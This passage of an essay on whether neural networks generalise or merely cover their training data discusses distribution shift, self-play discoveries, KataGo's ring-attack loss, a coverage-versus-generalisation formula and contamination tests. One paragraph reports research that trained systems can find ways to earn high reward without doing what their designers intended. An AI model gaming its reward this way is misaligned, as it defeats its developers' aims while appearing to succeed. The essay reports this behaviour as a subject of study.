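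Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three of the researchers who did most to develop deep learning, took a position between these extremes in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). They expected larger networks and more data to improve performance a great deal, but thought scaling alone could not overcome some deficiencies. One was that networks coped less well than people when the source of their inputs changed. They wrote that people can understand new combinations of familiar concepts, even very unlikely ones, and adapt to a change after a few examples. They hoped to build networks that could do the same, and did not regard the problem as a permanent limit of deep learning.

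Dharna and colleagues argue that trained models can do more than interpolate. They say reinforcement learning can create new knowledge because it rewards any strategy that works, even one that no person has tried. Besides AlphaGo's move 37, they point to Libratus, a poker program that beat champions in 2017 partly by making larger bets than top players used at the time. In an interview they quote, David Silver describes self-play as millions of small discoveries that build on one another.

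This explains how a program can go beyond the people it learned from, but it does not mean the program will perform well under a distribution shift. KataGo also learned by self-play, and it was still brittle enough to lose to the ring attack.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the search that finds a brilliant move can also find a way to earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and that general models can make this problem worse. Their 26 anecdotes, collected from more than 100 researchers, show convincingly that both results occur, but not how often.

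### Telling coverage from generalisation

A single test score can't separate coverage from generalisation. Suppose a share c of the test cases are of a kind found in the training data. If the network gets a share a of these right, and a share b of the others, then

score = c × a + (1 − c) × b

The table shows how two very different improvements could produce the same score.

| Network | Familiar cases (c) | Accuracy on familiar cases (a) | Accuracy on unfamiliar cases (b) | Score |
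|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Wider coverage | 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Better generalisation | 20% | 90% | 85% | 86% |

The second and third networks would perform equally well as long as the inputs resembled the test, but not if the inputs changed. On a set with no familiar cases, the second would score 50% and the third 85%. Dividing cases into familiar and unfamiliar is a simplification, since a sketch of a dog is partly familiar to a network that has seen sketches of cats.

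The most direct way to test whether broader training data improves generalisation is to remove a whole kind of input from the data, as the 2024 CLIP experiment did with renditions. Researchers would remove all sketches from a narrow dataset and a broad one, train a network on each, and compare the networks on sketches. If the network trained on broad data still did much better, familiarity with sketches could not be the reason. The researchers would also need to compare networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, since a better network tends to do better everywhere.

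Radford and colleagues noted in 2021 that removing test material before training requires knowing every future test in advance, and that adding a new test means expensive retraining. They instead looked for duplicates after training. Across 35 sets of test pictures, the median overlap with CLIP's training data was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a search for duplicates cannot rule out broader familiarity. The pruned LAION data, for example, still contained 12 million renditions.

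Outside researchers usually can't do even this much with the leading general models, because developers do not publish the full training data. They can write new test questions after a model's release, which rules out exact copies in the training data but not thousands of similar questions. They can also change a rule at random, as Mitchell and Lewis did with the alphabet, although a developer may have trained the model on puzzles with changed rules. If the model does well, they still don't know c, a or b, but if it does badly on a variant that people find easy, they have found brittleness without seeing the training data.

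The developers have the data, so they could run the experiment on a smaller model. They could train it with and without one kind of task, removing that task completely in the second case, and publish both scores. Open mathematical problems have no known answers to remove, but the same experiment could show how much a model's success on them depends on having trained on closely related proofs.
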